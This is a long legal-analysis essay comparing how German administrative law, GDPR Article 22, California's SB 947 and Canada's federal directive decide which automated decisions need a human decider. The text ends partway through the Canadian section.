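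Suppose a benefit is available only to people with a monthly income of up to €1,500, and a claimant earns €1,520. The agency has no choice to make and nothing to evaluate, so the test of discretion would let software refuse her. But benefits come under the Social Code, which lets software decide only if nothing in her file gives a reason to involve an official. Authorities often go further than the law demands. Ludwigs and Velling mention that in practice authorities always send some kinds of case to an official, such as refusals of something that would benefit the applicant. This practice depends on whether the applicant loses, a criterion found in none of the three provisions.

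German licensing law requires the authority to refuse a pub licence if the facts suggest that the applicant lacks the necessary "reliability" (Zuverlässigkeit). The authority may consider unpaid taxes or an old conviction for receiving stolen goods, and has to judge whether the applicant will run the business properly. Like "dangerous" or "suspicious", "reliable" both describes and evaluates.

On its wording, section 35a's test of discretion does not reserve this second refusal for a human. The licensing statute requires that the authority "must" refuse, which leaves no discretion, and German courts interpret and apply the term "reliability" afresh, which leaves the authority no margin of appreciation. The only obstacle is the section's first condition, that legislation must permit the automation of pub licences. Yet the committee's own reason for the test, that assessing an individual case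 takes human will, clearly applies to the publican. The test is therefore under-inclusive by Schauer's method, which measures a rule against its purpose.

The test is also over-inclusive. A café that wants to put tables on the pavement usually needs a permit that the town may grant or withhold. Hardly anyone would be worse off if software approved a third table, but section 35a requires an official to decide because the town has discretion.

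Critics also point to serious decisions that involve no discretion. A German driver who reaches eight penalty points must lose her licence, and if she is a courier she probably loses her job too. This is a weaker objection to the test than the publican's case, because an official would have to apply the same rule and could not spare the courier even if she had children to feed. An official could catch a mistake in the register, which is a good reason for a human check. But people who find the outcome harsh are objecting to the rule, and having an official apply it would not answer their objection.

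### Whether discretion stays put

Authorities can shrink discretion by writing guidelines. If the town instructs its staff to allow café tables wherever a metre and a half of pavement stays clear, and staff always follow the instruction, each case comes down to a measurement. The constitutional principle of equal treatment then pushes the town to decide the next case the same way. Legislators can go further and replace "may" with "must", as the 2016 reform did for late tax returns. Tax offices had been free to decide whether to impose a surcharge, but the law now generally obliges them to impose one if an annual return has not arrived within fourteen months of the end of the year it covers. This change in the law allowed machines to take the decision, even though the facts of the cases were the same as before.

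German doctrine answers the first half of this objection. A guideline governs typical cases, and an official who applies it without asking whether the case is unusual commits a legal error, because she has failed to exercise her discretion. A café outside a school for blind children might be an unusual case. On this view, section 35a preserves the duty to notice exceptions. This reply is sound, but it brings the test of discretion close to the "no reason" test, which also assigns ordinary cases to machines and unusual ones to people. The reply does not answer the second half, because a legislature that writes "must" removes both the discretion and the duty.

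Even a bound decision may depend on a judgement about the facts. German basic income support counts a partner's income, and for unmarried couples the agency must ask whether the two intend to take responsibility for each other. Flatmates who share their shopping may or may not meet this test. The law presumes the intention after a year of living together, which software can check, and leaves the claimant to rebut it. The benefit calculation looks purely arithmetical but then depends on a presumption about the couple's intentions. Full automation leaves this question to the machine, whereas under partial automation an official would have settled it beforehand.

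The bill published by the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg to add section 35a to state law also requires authorities using automatic equipment to consider facts a person reports that the automatic procedure would miss. The federal Act contains a matching duty. This duty mainly helps claimants who know which facts matter.

### The defence from familiarity

Defenders of the test reply that courts routinely apply the concept of discretion, unlike "significance" or "human dignity". An authority planning a new system, or a citizen's lawyer, can look up how judges have read the statute. This is an advantage over a test that courts would have to develop from nothing, and it answers the charge that the line is too vague to use.

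It does not show that the line follows a relevant feature. German courts developed these categories to settle how far judges may second-guess officials, and both groups are human. But that purpose may supply a better argument for the line than the committee's remark about human will. If software wrongly refuses the publican a licence, she can sue, and a judge will decide afresh whether she is reliable. If software orders the demolition of a house, a judge will ask only whether the order stayed within the limits of the authority's discretion, so a harsh but lawful order will stand. Because no one outside the authority judges whether such an order was the right choice, an official should.

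This argument explains why the test covers demolition and examination marks but leaves out reliability. Its weakness is that it assumes people will sue. People who cannot afford a lawyer, or who believe the computer is right, may never reach a human, and they are more likely to have been refused a benefit than planning permission.

### The reform under way

In December 2025 the federal government and the states agreed on a programme of administrative reform, the *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda*. They committed to revising their procedure laws by the end of 2027 to make the use of AI easier. The federation is to create a rule that allows AI unless a statute forbids it, and the agreement names section 35a as a place for this rule.

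According to the Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026), the amendments that parliament passed in May and June 2026 make it easier to deal with authorities electronically. The government planned to put a further bill on the Administrative Procedure Act to the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026. That bill is also meant to widen deemed approval, under which a permit counts as granted if the authority misses its deadline. Some trade licences already work this way, so German law accepts that an applicant can obtain a licence without any official deciding to grant it, at least when the result favours her.

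In June 2026 the interior ministry drafted a law on AI in immigration offices, the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026). The ministry justifies the plan by citing rising numbers of applications, a shortage of staff and inconsistent practice between offices. Residence law leaves officials a good deal of discretion, and inconsistency is to be expected when many people exercise it separately. Using software to remove that inconsistency may also remove some of the weighing of individual cases.

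The 2025 agreement reverses the first condition of section 35a and does not mention the second, the ban on automating discretion. At present a legislature has to approve each kind of automated ruling, which is why an official still decides the publican's application. Under the new rule, even if the ban survives, machines could take any bound decision unless a statute excluded it. Legislators would have to work out which decisions to exclude, and the test of discretion could not help them, because bound decisions involve no discretion.

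## Article 22 of the GDPR and the test of significant effects

European data protection law restricts automated decisions based on how they affect people, unlike the German test of discretion, which does not stop software from withdrawing a courier's driving licence. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied throughout the EU since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. It binds companies and most public authorities, and it is the best-known attempt to reserve decisions for humans by law according to what is at stake.

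### The right and its exceptions

Recital 71 of the regulation gives two examples of decisions people need not accept from a machine: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. The mortgage refusal that a critic would leave to software closely resembles the first.

Article 22 has exceptions, however. A machine may take the decision if

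- automation is necessary for making or performing a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or
- the person has explicitly consented.

Germany's automated tax assessments rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person state their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 22 therefore fully reserves a decision for humans only where no exception applies, and otherwise amounts to a right to contest it. Machines may use sensitive data, such as health records, for these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

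Yuval Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023) traces the idea behind Article 22 to a French law of 1978, which restricted decisions about human conduct that relied on automated profiles. An EU directive of 1995 then required every member state to create a similar right. Huq found that neither law had much practical effect, and that there was little evidence of why European legislators wanted the right. One scholar attributed it to a worry that automation would reduce people's role in shaping important decisions. Huq called this a tautology because it does not explain why that role matters.

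### Why consent can lift the bar

Consent does not lower the stakes of a decision. A family whose mortgage application fails loses the same house whether or not they consented to an automated decision. If high stakes alone were the reason for a human to decide, Article 22's exception for consent would make no sense.

Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but it allows these to be fully automated if the person explicitly consents. This combination makes sense if the right protects people's control over how others decide about them. Surgeons ask permission before a dangerous operation because the patient has so much to lose, and the permission makes the operation acceptable without making it safer. Similarly, the stakes would determine when an applicant's control is worth protecting. The applicant could use that control to choose the machine, perhaps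 because it answers in a minute instead of a week.

The contract exception needs a different explanation. In its 2018 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection regulators, gave the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may need software to draw up a shortlist. The rejected applicants have not agreed to anything. The employer's justification is that reading every application would take too much work, but the decision matters as much to each applicant as it would if only ten people had applied.

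Dignity, as a rationale for the rule, is also hard to reconcile with the exceptions. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, derives the rule from the idea that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's evaluation. Helbing points out that EU law permits no limits on human dignity, so the exceptions would be unlawful if every automated decision violated it. He concludes that in practice the rule mainly protects people against incorrect or discriminatory results. Susienka, who thinks that handing a grave decision to a machine also degrades the person who should have taken it, could object that an applicant's consent does not release a loan officer from the officer's own obligations.

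The protection Article 22 gives also depends on how freely people consent to automated decisions. The GDPR defines consent narrowly, but Huq can imagine private companies collecting it routinely. Someone with offers from five lenders can reject an automated decision and go elsewhere, but someone with one lender left has little choice and probably more to lose. Consent therefore tends to be less free when the stakes are high, which is a good reason to apply the consent exception strictly in the gravest cases.

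### What counts as significant

Article 22 covers solely automated decisions that have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on a person. A legal effect is easy to recognise but may be trivial. A notice demanding the German broadcasting fee creates a debt, so Article 22 as worded covers the notice however small the sum, and broadcasters need a statute to automate it. A "similarly significant" effect is closer to what people care about, but it is harder to identify because it is a matter of degree.

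The Working Party looked for effects that considerably change someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, last a long time or exclude people. Its examples included decisions about credit, healthcare, jobs and university places. It thought targeted advertising usually does not have such effects. Huq notes that this could depend on how intrusive the targeting is, what the person expects, how the advertisement reaches them and whether the advertiser knows the person is vulnerable. An advertisement for a high-interest loan may be harmless to most readers but significant for someone deep in debt.

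Courts have also had to decide which effects count as significant. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In 2025, the EU Court of Justice had to decide what explanation the customer could demand. The right to an explanation applies to the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. In Amsterdam, a district court found in 2021 that Uber's software for matching drivers with passengers did not significantly affect the drivers, but the court of appeal found in 2023 that it did.

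The significance of a decision's effects is a sound basis for drawing the line, but any cut-off between a €10 contract and a €9 one would be arbitrary, like the €50,000 loan threshold. A more practical difficulty is that the loss depends on the customer. Being without a phone contract is a nuisance for most people, but a casual worker may lose shifts. "Significant" is a standard applied case by case, yet the company must know beforehand whether a human has to decide, and it usually doesn't know which kind of customer it has. Legislators could instead list the covered decisions, such as credit and jobs, but that list would miss the casual worker's phone contract.

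Article 22 also applies its test of significance to each person separately. If a shop's software overcharges a million customers by €2 each, it takes €2 million without affecting anyone significantly. This gap is serious if human decisions are meant to prevent harm, but much smaller if they are meant to give each person a hearing, because hardly anyone would want one over €2.

*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* bases the test on the kind of outcome rather than on how much someone loses. Not being selected in a transaction does not cross the threshold, but an algorithm that flags, downranks or penalises people does, because it changes their standing in a system and so their future opportunities. This explains why Uber's matching might matter more than the fare for any single trip. The distinction fits recruitment less well, since an applicant rejected by software has merely not been selected,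 yet recital 71 lists recruitment as an example of a decision with significant effects.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender turned down a loan application, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and its general method but kept the weighting secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

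The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the credit agency that produced the score, would owe the applicant no explanation of its scoring, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated. The judges treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person does not invoke it, a point on which scholars had disagreed.

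The only court decision Huq found on the 1995 version of the right came from Germany, and it placed credit scoring outside the rule. The line had moved considerably by 2023, although refused borrowers had as much to lose at the time of the German decision.

Robbins would class "a 90% chance of repayment" as a descriptive output, which machines may produce. The Court counted it as a decision because of how lenders use it. Hardly anyone wants a person to calculate the probability by hand. A SCHUFA employee who reviews the score can correct a wrong entry but cannot grant the loan. The ruling therefore does more to secure the applicant's right to an explanation than to ensure that a person decides on the loan.

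The ruling also leaves a question of degree, since lenders can rely on a score more or less strongly. Many have an employee sign off the result, but under the Working Party guidelines a token signature does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Huq notes that the GDPR leaves unclear whether a meaningful review has to reconsider the merits or only check the procedure. The Amsterdam court of appeal found that humans had played little more than a symbolic role when Uber blocked some drivers' accounts.

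Agreement with the software does not prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping. A loan officer who accepts 98 of 100 recommendations may never open the files, or the software may have been right 98 times. Her bank could find out by giving her some files with deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many she catches. If she catches none, her review does not change the result, and the decisions are solely automated even if the bank's procedures require human review.

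Banks have a reason to prefer that a person sign off on their decisions. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local authorities, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also a compliance task in its own right. A company can therefore use a reviewer to take its decisions outside Article 22, and applicants then lose the right to contest them under that article. An applicant may be worse off with a hurried human review than with a fully automated decision and a proper appeal.

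### Changes in Britain and Brussels

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now use software for significant decisions on almost any lawful basis. They must tell people about such decisions, provide human intervention and let people object. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and it lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful and which effects are significant. It keeps a prohibition like the old one only for decisions that use sensitive data.

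In Britain, then, whether someone gets these safeguards depends on the stakes, but whether a human must decide depends on the kind of data. A bank's software can refuse a mortgage because of the applicant's income. If the software also uses a health record, the bank needs either explicit consent or both a strong public interest and a further legal ground. The applicant loses the house either way. Sensitive data increase the risk of discrimination, which a human reviewer might notice. But an applicant may prefer that no bank employee reads about their illness, so the sensitivity of the data is at best an ambiguous reason to require a human decision.

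The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would have kept the threshold of significant effects and the three exceptions, but allowed a company to rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. On a strict reading of the existing exception, automation is rarely "necessary", because a bank can nearly always employ someone to read applications. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

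National governments did not take up the idea. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that a compromise text circulating in the Council, where the governments negotiate, appeared to have removed the change. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, and the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), mentions no change to Article 22. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament settles its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026). Until the institutions agree on a new text, the 2018 wording stays in force.

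The British reform and the Commission's proposal both moved the line between human and machine decisions to simplify the rules and make compliance cheaper. Neither was based on a claim that being refused a mortgage now mattered less. Supporters of Article 22 can reply that a significant effect may be one good reason among several for reserving a decision for humans, and that governments have to weigh it against cost.

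### Huq's case against the right

Whether governments should defend Article 22 depends on what it achieves. Huq wrote about decisions by public authorities that coerce people or grant benefits, and tested the right against each of four possible grounds for it.

On accuracy, Huq argues that no legal system promises everyone a correct result. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, and so accept some wrongful convictions. Accuracy is a property of the whole system, and he cites evidence that software often makes fewer errors than officials on tasks both can do. Software's errors may still fall more heavily on one racial group, but officials can distribute errors unfairly too, and he expects them to make more of them.

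The affected person's interest in being heard is harder to dismiss. Huq takes his main example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her in error. No one found the mistake until a conscientious official looked into it.

Huq replies that such cases hide the errors reviewers add. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and every claimant asks for a review. A reviewer corrects 40 of the 50 mistakes but also reverses 8% of the 950 correct refusals, which creates 76 new errors. The total rises from 50 to 86. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

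*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

where *e* is the share of refusals that are wrong, *c* is the chance that the reviewer reverses a wrong refusal, and *w* is the chance that the reviewer reverses a correct one. If 5% of refusals are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of those, *w* has to stay below about 4.2%.

Huq's evidence that reviewers miss this target comes mostly from criminal justice, where studies found that probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate. Predicting who will reoffend is a different task from noticing that a record belongs to another person, which a reviewer can often check with a phone call. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If refusing help to someone who needs it is twice as bad as paying someone who does not qualify, the 40 corrections outweigh the 76 new mistakes.

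He also objects to review on three other grounds. People with money and education are more likely to appeal, whether or not they deserve to win. Where the law lists all the relevant facts, a claimant's other reasons cannot change the result. If the software lacks a relevant fact, adding it helps everyone, whereas an appeal helps one person. That last argument is good advice for an agency, but it would not have helped Taylor while she waited for the fix.

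Huq doubts that a human decision shows people more respect, either. Someone who claims benefits may find it humiliating to have a stranger rank them in a few minutes, and may feel less judged by a machine. People who hope a human will show mercy are hoping for a favour they have no right to.

Some defenders appeal to the state's duty to give reasons and to treat people as individuals. Huq answers that officials often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. Decisions made by software do have reasons behind them, but the software's designers settled those reasons in advance.

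He takes the complaint about individual treatment more seriously, and explains it with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, can guess that the screen is blue, while a friend walking past can see that it is. Had the screen been another colour, the friend would have believed something else, but the owner would have made the same guess. If courts punished people on evidence like the owner's, obeying the law would not protect anyone from punishment, so punishment would not deter. This argument supports at most a limit on findings of past fault, but the state mostly uses machine learning to make predictions.

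The final ground is harm to people other than the subject of the decision. Requiring human decisions might slow down a state that could otherwise coerce people cheaply, or let the law develop as officials meet new cases. It might also counteract automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine instead of checking. Huq accepts that these benefits are possible but thinks an individual right is a poor way to get them, because the benefits would depend on who happens to use the right. Regular audits would be a more reliable check on automation bias.

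Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk of reoffending do reoffend. Huq also requires the tool to meet the industry's usual performance standards, to respect due process, privacy and equality, and not to depend on flawed training data. He leaves the details to later work.

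Taylor could not have learned from a refusal whether the software was well calibrated, so under this right someone else would have to test it. The software might also have passed, since a good system can still confuse two people. Huq accepts this consequence and says the pertinent question is whether a flawed system classified her. If she also has a claim to have her own case corrected, she needs some form of appeal, and it is hard to see how an appeal could work without a human when the software's data are wrong.

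Huq himself would keep machines away from decisions that have an ethical element, lack enough past data, or offer nothing measurable to predict. He bases this line on what machines could do in 2020 and the foreseeable future, so it is a limit of competence, like those Moor discussed, and would shift if machines improved.

### A better decision, a human right or more agency

In his Regulatory Review article on a right to a better decision, the law professor Cary Coglianese agrees with Huq and adds examples from business. Buyers and sellers on eBay can settle disputes through a fully automated tool, and those who use it are apparently more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. He thinks many people might prefer an automated agency to years of waiting for an official, and that citizens may one day demand a right to machine decisions. Like Huq, he makes an exception for fundamental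 value choices. His examples show that people don't always want a human decision, but they are no reason to stop those who do want one from asking for it.

Shany argues that the right is well on its way to becoming a universal human right, citing how many governments have accepted it. A 2021 Chinese law lets people reject solely automated decisions that have a significant impact on them, and an African Union treaty containing the right entered into force in 2023. He also lists lawmakers' reasons for the right, including arbitrary power, discrimination, the lack of anyone accountable, and the indignity of replacing a person with their "data shadow".

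Huq examined and rejected many of these reasons, and counting treaties does not answer his objections. Shany's longer article, *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision Under International Human Rights Law*, describes his criteria as "mostly descriptive" in its abstract (International Law Reporter, 2023). They identify how lawmakers have justified new human rights, and he does not propose how lawmakers should justify them. The treaties also protect different things. Convention 108+, a Council of Europe treaty on personal data, only rules out significant automated decisions taken without considering the person's views.

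Shany expects a human right to be inalienable, which seems to conflict with Article 22's exception for consent. The conflict disappears if consent covers a single decision, just as a patient who agrees to one operation can still refuse the next. A bank's standard terms that waived the right to a human decision for the life of a mortgage would be harder to defend.

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), concludes that Article 22 has achieved none of the purposes people have given for it, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. Unlike Huq, he wants the law to strengthen human agency by involving people before, after and above the "loop" in which software handles each case. At a mortgage lender, this might mean that borrowers' representatives help to choose the lending criteria, that refused applicants can contest the result, and that a regulator inspects the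 system. The lender could then leave the initial refusal to software, however much the applicant stood to lose.

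## California's law on firing by algorithm

California's legislators listed the decisions in which they wanted a human involved instead of letting companies judge how significant each decision is. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill (SB) 947, which forbids employers to discipline or dismiss an employee based on software alone. He had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. State senator Jerry McNerney wrote both bills, each known as the No Robo Bosses Act.

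The two texts define an automated decision system in the same way, as a process built on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that issues a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. The process must also assist or replace "human discretionary decisionmaking" and materially affect people. Calculators, spam filters and databases don't count. California uses discretion to determine which software the law covers, rather than which rulings need an official, as German law does. An employer that dismisses anyone with five unexcused absences might therefore argue that software counting the absences replaces no discretion.

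### What the two bills covered

The earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), protected both employees and independent contractors in the version that reached the governor. The signed text of the later bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), protects employees. The table shows what each bill required for particular decisions. Deactivation means shutting a gig worker out of the app that supplies their work.

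| Decision | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Notice to applicants | No specific duty |
| Promotion and pay | Notice before the employer uses the software | No specific duty |
| Discipline or termination of an employee | Notice before use and after the decision; no sole reliance on software; human review if the employer relies primarily on it | Notice after the decision; no sole reliance on software; human corroboration if the employer relies primarily on it |
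| Deactivation, or discipline or termination of a contractor | Same as for an employee | No specific duty |

SB 7 would also have stopped employers from using customer ratings as the only or primary data for any of these decisions. Both bills ban using software for some purposes, such as inferring an employee's religion, disability or other protected status, or breaking employment law. These bans apply even when a human is involved, so they limit what software may do without reserving any decisions for people.

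SB 7 would not have required a human to decide whom to hire or promote. SB 7 and SB 947 reserve nearly the same decisions for humans, and the main difference is that SB 7 also covered contractors. SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027. A summary in the National Law Review wrongly describes SB 7 as prohibiting employers from relying primarily on AI in hiring and promotion, and gives SB 947's effective date as 1 January 2027.

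SB 947 is stricter than SB 7 in one respect. SB 7 required a reviewer to look at the software's output and any other relevant information, but did not specify what followed if the output was wrong. Under SB 947, the employer may not use an output that it cannot corroborate, or that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

### The timecard example

The same National Law Review summary gives the example of software that reads employees' timecards and flags one of them as chronically absent. A human looks at her file and finds that she is on protected leave, so the employer may not use the flag to discipline or dismiss her.

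What the law requires depends on how the employer uses the flag.

- If the software sends her a dismissal letter and nobody looks at the case, the employer has relied solely on the software, which is illegal.
- If a manager wants to dismiss her mainly because of the flag, a human must first corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell her that it relied primarily on software.
- If a manager was already dismissing her for poor work and the flag only added a detail, neither duty applies.

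An employer that relies solely on software also relies primarily on it, so the corroboration duty already covers that employer. The ban on sole reliance therefore adds little except clarity. The corroboration duty goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR, which stops applying once a human has had a meaningful part in the decision.

The corroboration may be weak, however. The human may use supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews or interviews, but may also use the data that went into the software's output. Here those data are the timecards, which confirm that she was absent. Only the personnel file shows that she was on leave, and the statute does not require the reviewer to open it. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) therefore overstates the duty when it reports that humans must bring their own evidence. The July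 2026 version required an "independent investigation", but the Assembly weakened this requirement in August. The employee could still complain that the dismissal broke the law on protected leave, but only after losing her job.

### How much reliance is primary

The statute doesn't define "primarily relies", and a law-firm analysis in the National Law Review (2026) predicts litigation over the phrase's meaning. Reliance is a matter of degree, and it is unclear what should be measured. Suppose a warehouse's software picks out ten of its 1,000 employees for possible dismissal. A manager reads the ten files carefully and dismisses four people. She relied on the files if the test is what persuaded her, but on the software if the test is whether the four would have lost their jobs without it, because she would never have opened their files otherwise.

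Once someone has shown that an automated system was used in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law's rules. But an employer that believes its reliance was not primary sends no notice, so a dismissed employee may never learn that software was involved. She also cannot sue directly under the act, which the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce with a penalty of $500 per violation.

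### Decisions against the worker

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, quotes Newsom's objections to SB 7 in his veto message. He said SB 7 would burden businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" with notices, and that its limit on customer ratings would take away a useful way of "rewarding high-performing employees". The second objection suggests requiring a human only for decisions against a worker. The bill SB 947 fits this criterion, since the decisions it covers, discipline and termination, are always adverse.

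A good argument for this criterion is that an employee who loses her job by mistake has grounds for complaint, while one who gets an undeserved bonus does not. When only dismissals are checked, the reviewer can block a dismissal that the software recommends but is never asked to look for people the software has missed. The reviewer's mistakes therefore tend to keep people in jobs they should have lost. That is acceptable if wrongful dismissal is usually the worse error, much as criminal courts accept some wrongful acquittals. But wrongly keeping a nurse who endangers patients may be just as bad or worse, and SB 947 requires no human check when software clears her.

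The criterion is not always clear, because whether a decision is adverse depends on what the worker is compared with. The committee's analysis describes a company whose cameras lowered van drivers' scores when other cars cut them off, so the drivers lost their chance of a bonus. If the company had instead paid the money as wages and deducted it after a bad score, the drivers would have ended up with the same pay, but the deduction would have looked like a penalty. SB 947 probably covers the deduction but not the missed bonus. Similarly, if five employees apply for one promotion and software gives it to the best performer, the software has also turned down the other four.

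California counts a decision as adverse only if the employee loses something she already has or gets a mark against her, whereas German authorities that send refusals of a benefit to an official count a refusal as adverse. One reason for California's narrower definition is that people sign leases and arrange childcare around the job they hold, and a dismissal upsets those plans, while a missed promotion usually doesn't.

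### Applicants, contractors and written warnings

The same reason could explain why SB 947 leaves out job applicants, who have not yet arranged their lives around the job. Employers also know less about applicants than about employees. Most of the evidence that the act suggests for corroboration, such as evaluations and personnel files, does not exist for someone who has never worked for the employer. But an unemployed person whom the same software rejects at thirty companies may lose more than a dismissed employee who finds another job within a week.

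The evidence against hiring software is also at least as strong as the evidence against disciplinary software. The committee's analysis reports that the journalist Hilke Schellmann consistently scored highly on a hiring tool while reading aloud an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German. California does regulate such tools in other ways. The law firm Fisher Phillips points to privacy rules on notice, access and opting out, and civil rights rules that encourage employers to audit for bias. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom wanted to see how well the privacy rules worked before adding a new law. That is a reasonable ground for waiting, but it applies to dismissals too, because he said the rules partly covered them.

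SB 947's omission of contractors is harder to defend. A driver who has worked through one app for five years has a record with the company and has probably planned around the income. California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2025) argued that a contract, not employment law, should govern how a contractor's work ends. It gave the example of software catching an IT contractor interfering with customers' accounts. Under SB 7, it argued, the company could not remove the contractor without giving notice, investigating and handing over data. But an employee could do the same thing, and SB 947 protects employees. The delay would also be shorter under SB 947, since a manager could corroborate the finding from the access logs.

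A better argument is that contractors can bargain for their own terms and spread their risk. An IT consultant who loses one of her ten clients keeps most of her income. Drivers cannot usually negotiate with an app individually, but Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Drop Opposition to California Driver Union Bill* describes a deal that lets about 800,000 of them bargain collectively while remaining contractors. They might win human review of deactivations that way, but until they do, they have only a chance of getting the protection that employees receive automatically.

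SB 947 covers all discipline and does not define the term, so a written warning for arriving four minutes late presumably counts. Warnings can lead to dismissal, which is a reason to cover them, though the law seems over-inclusive in treating them alongside a driver's deactivation. If an employer dismisses people after three warnings and software has issued all three unchecked, the human who reviews the dismissal will find three warnings on file and confirm it. Checking each warning when it is issued catches the error while people still remember the day in question. This argument does not justify covering a reprimand that never counts towards anything.

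### Reasons of principle and compromises

Newsom said he wanted a law aimed at misuse, but a law based on documented misuse would have drawn the line elsewhere. The legislative analyses collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) give three examples from McNerney. A software developer missed three weeks of pay after his employer's system terminated him because of a data error. An algorithm set different wages for equally qualified nurses working through gig apps. Uber Eats suspended a driver after using ethnically biased facial recognition, and later settled with him. Of these workers, SB 947 protects only the software developer.

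Cost explains some of the narrowing. Sending notices about every scheduling tool would have been expensive and might have taught workers to ignore them. Officials also estimated that enforcing a version of SB 947 that covered contractors would cost between $600,000 and the low millions of dollars a year and bring as many as 4,000 complaints. Cost is a legitimate reason to limit a law, but it doesn't bear on whether a human should make a decision. It also doesn't fit the line the legislature drew, because legislators trying to save money with the least harm to workers would have dropped minor discipline, which is common and matters little, before deactivation.

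The union leader Lorena Gonzalez appealed to the principle of "the dignity of work" in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. That principle gives no reason to protect employees but not drivers. It also fits poorly with a clause that lets a union waive the act, although the agreement must then provide its own protection from algorithmic management.

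The exclusion of contractors looks like a compromise. SB 947 still covered them in July 2026, but the Assembly's amendments removed them, along with deactivation, pay and predictions about workers' behaviour. The deletion was hasty and left the word "deactivation" in the clause on the burden of proof. Uber, Lyft and DoorDash were among the bill's opponents. The Chamber also opposed SB 947, although the final scope resembles what it had suggested a year earlier in its veto request to Newsom, that notices should cover only "consequential, high-risk decisions such as termination or discipline".

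McNerney did not need to drop contractors to get a majority. SB 7, which covered them, passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 17 and the Senate by 28 to 9, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. SB 947, which left them out, passed by 53 to 14 and 28 to 10. Newsom did not sign SB 7, but his reported objections did not mention contractors. It is therefore a plausible guess, but only a guess, that dropping them helped to secure his signature on SB 947.

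A legislator who thought drivers deserved the same protection as employees could still have voted for SB 947 in good conscience, because protecting employees is better than protecting nobody. That reasoning does not weaken the case for protecting employees, but it also does not justify letting software alone end a driver's work. An employer or another legislature cannot cite the exclusion of drivers as evidence that their livelihoods matter less, since the people who wrote it may never have believed that.

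## Canada's graded scale of impact and reversibility

Canada's federal government sorts automated decision systems into four levels by how serious, lasting and reversible their effects are likely to be, and from the third level up a human must make the final decision. The rule comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019 and binds most federal departments. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees the federal administration. Departments must publish the scores that determine each system's level, which makes this line easier to examine than the one California's legislators drew between employees and drivers.

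The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers software that only assists an official. A department therefore can't avoid the rules by having an employee sign off on the software's output, whereas a company can try to do this under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Four levels and one change of decider

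| Level | Likely effects | Who may decide | Review and approval of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | Software | None required |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible, short-term | Software | One qualified expert reviews it |
| III | High, hard to reverse, ongoing | A human makes the final decision | One expert reviews it and the department's most senior official approves it |
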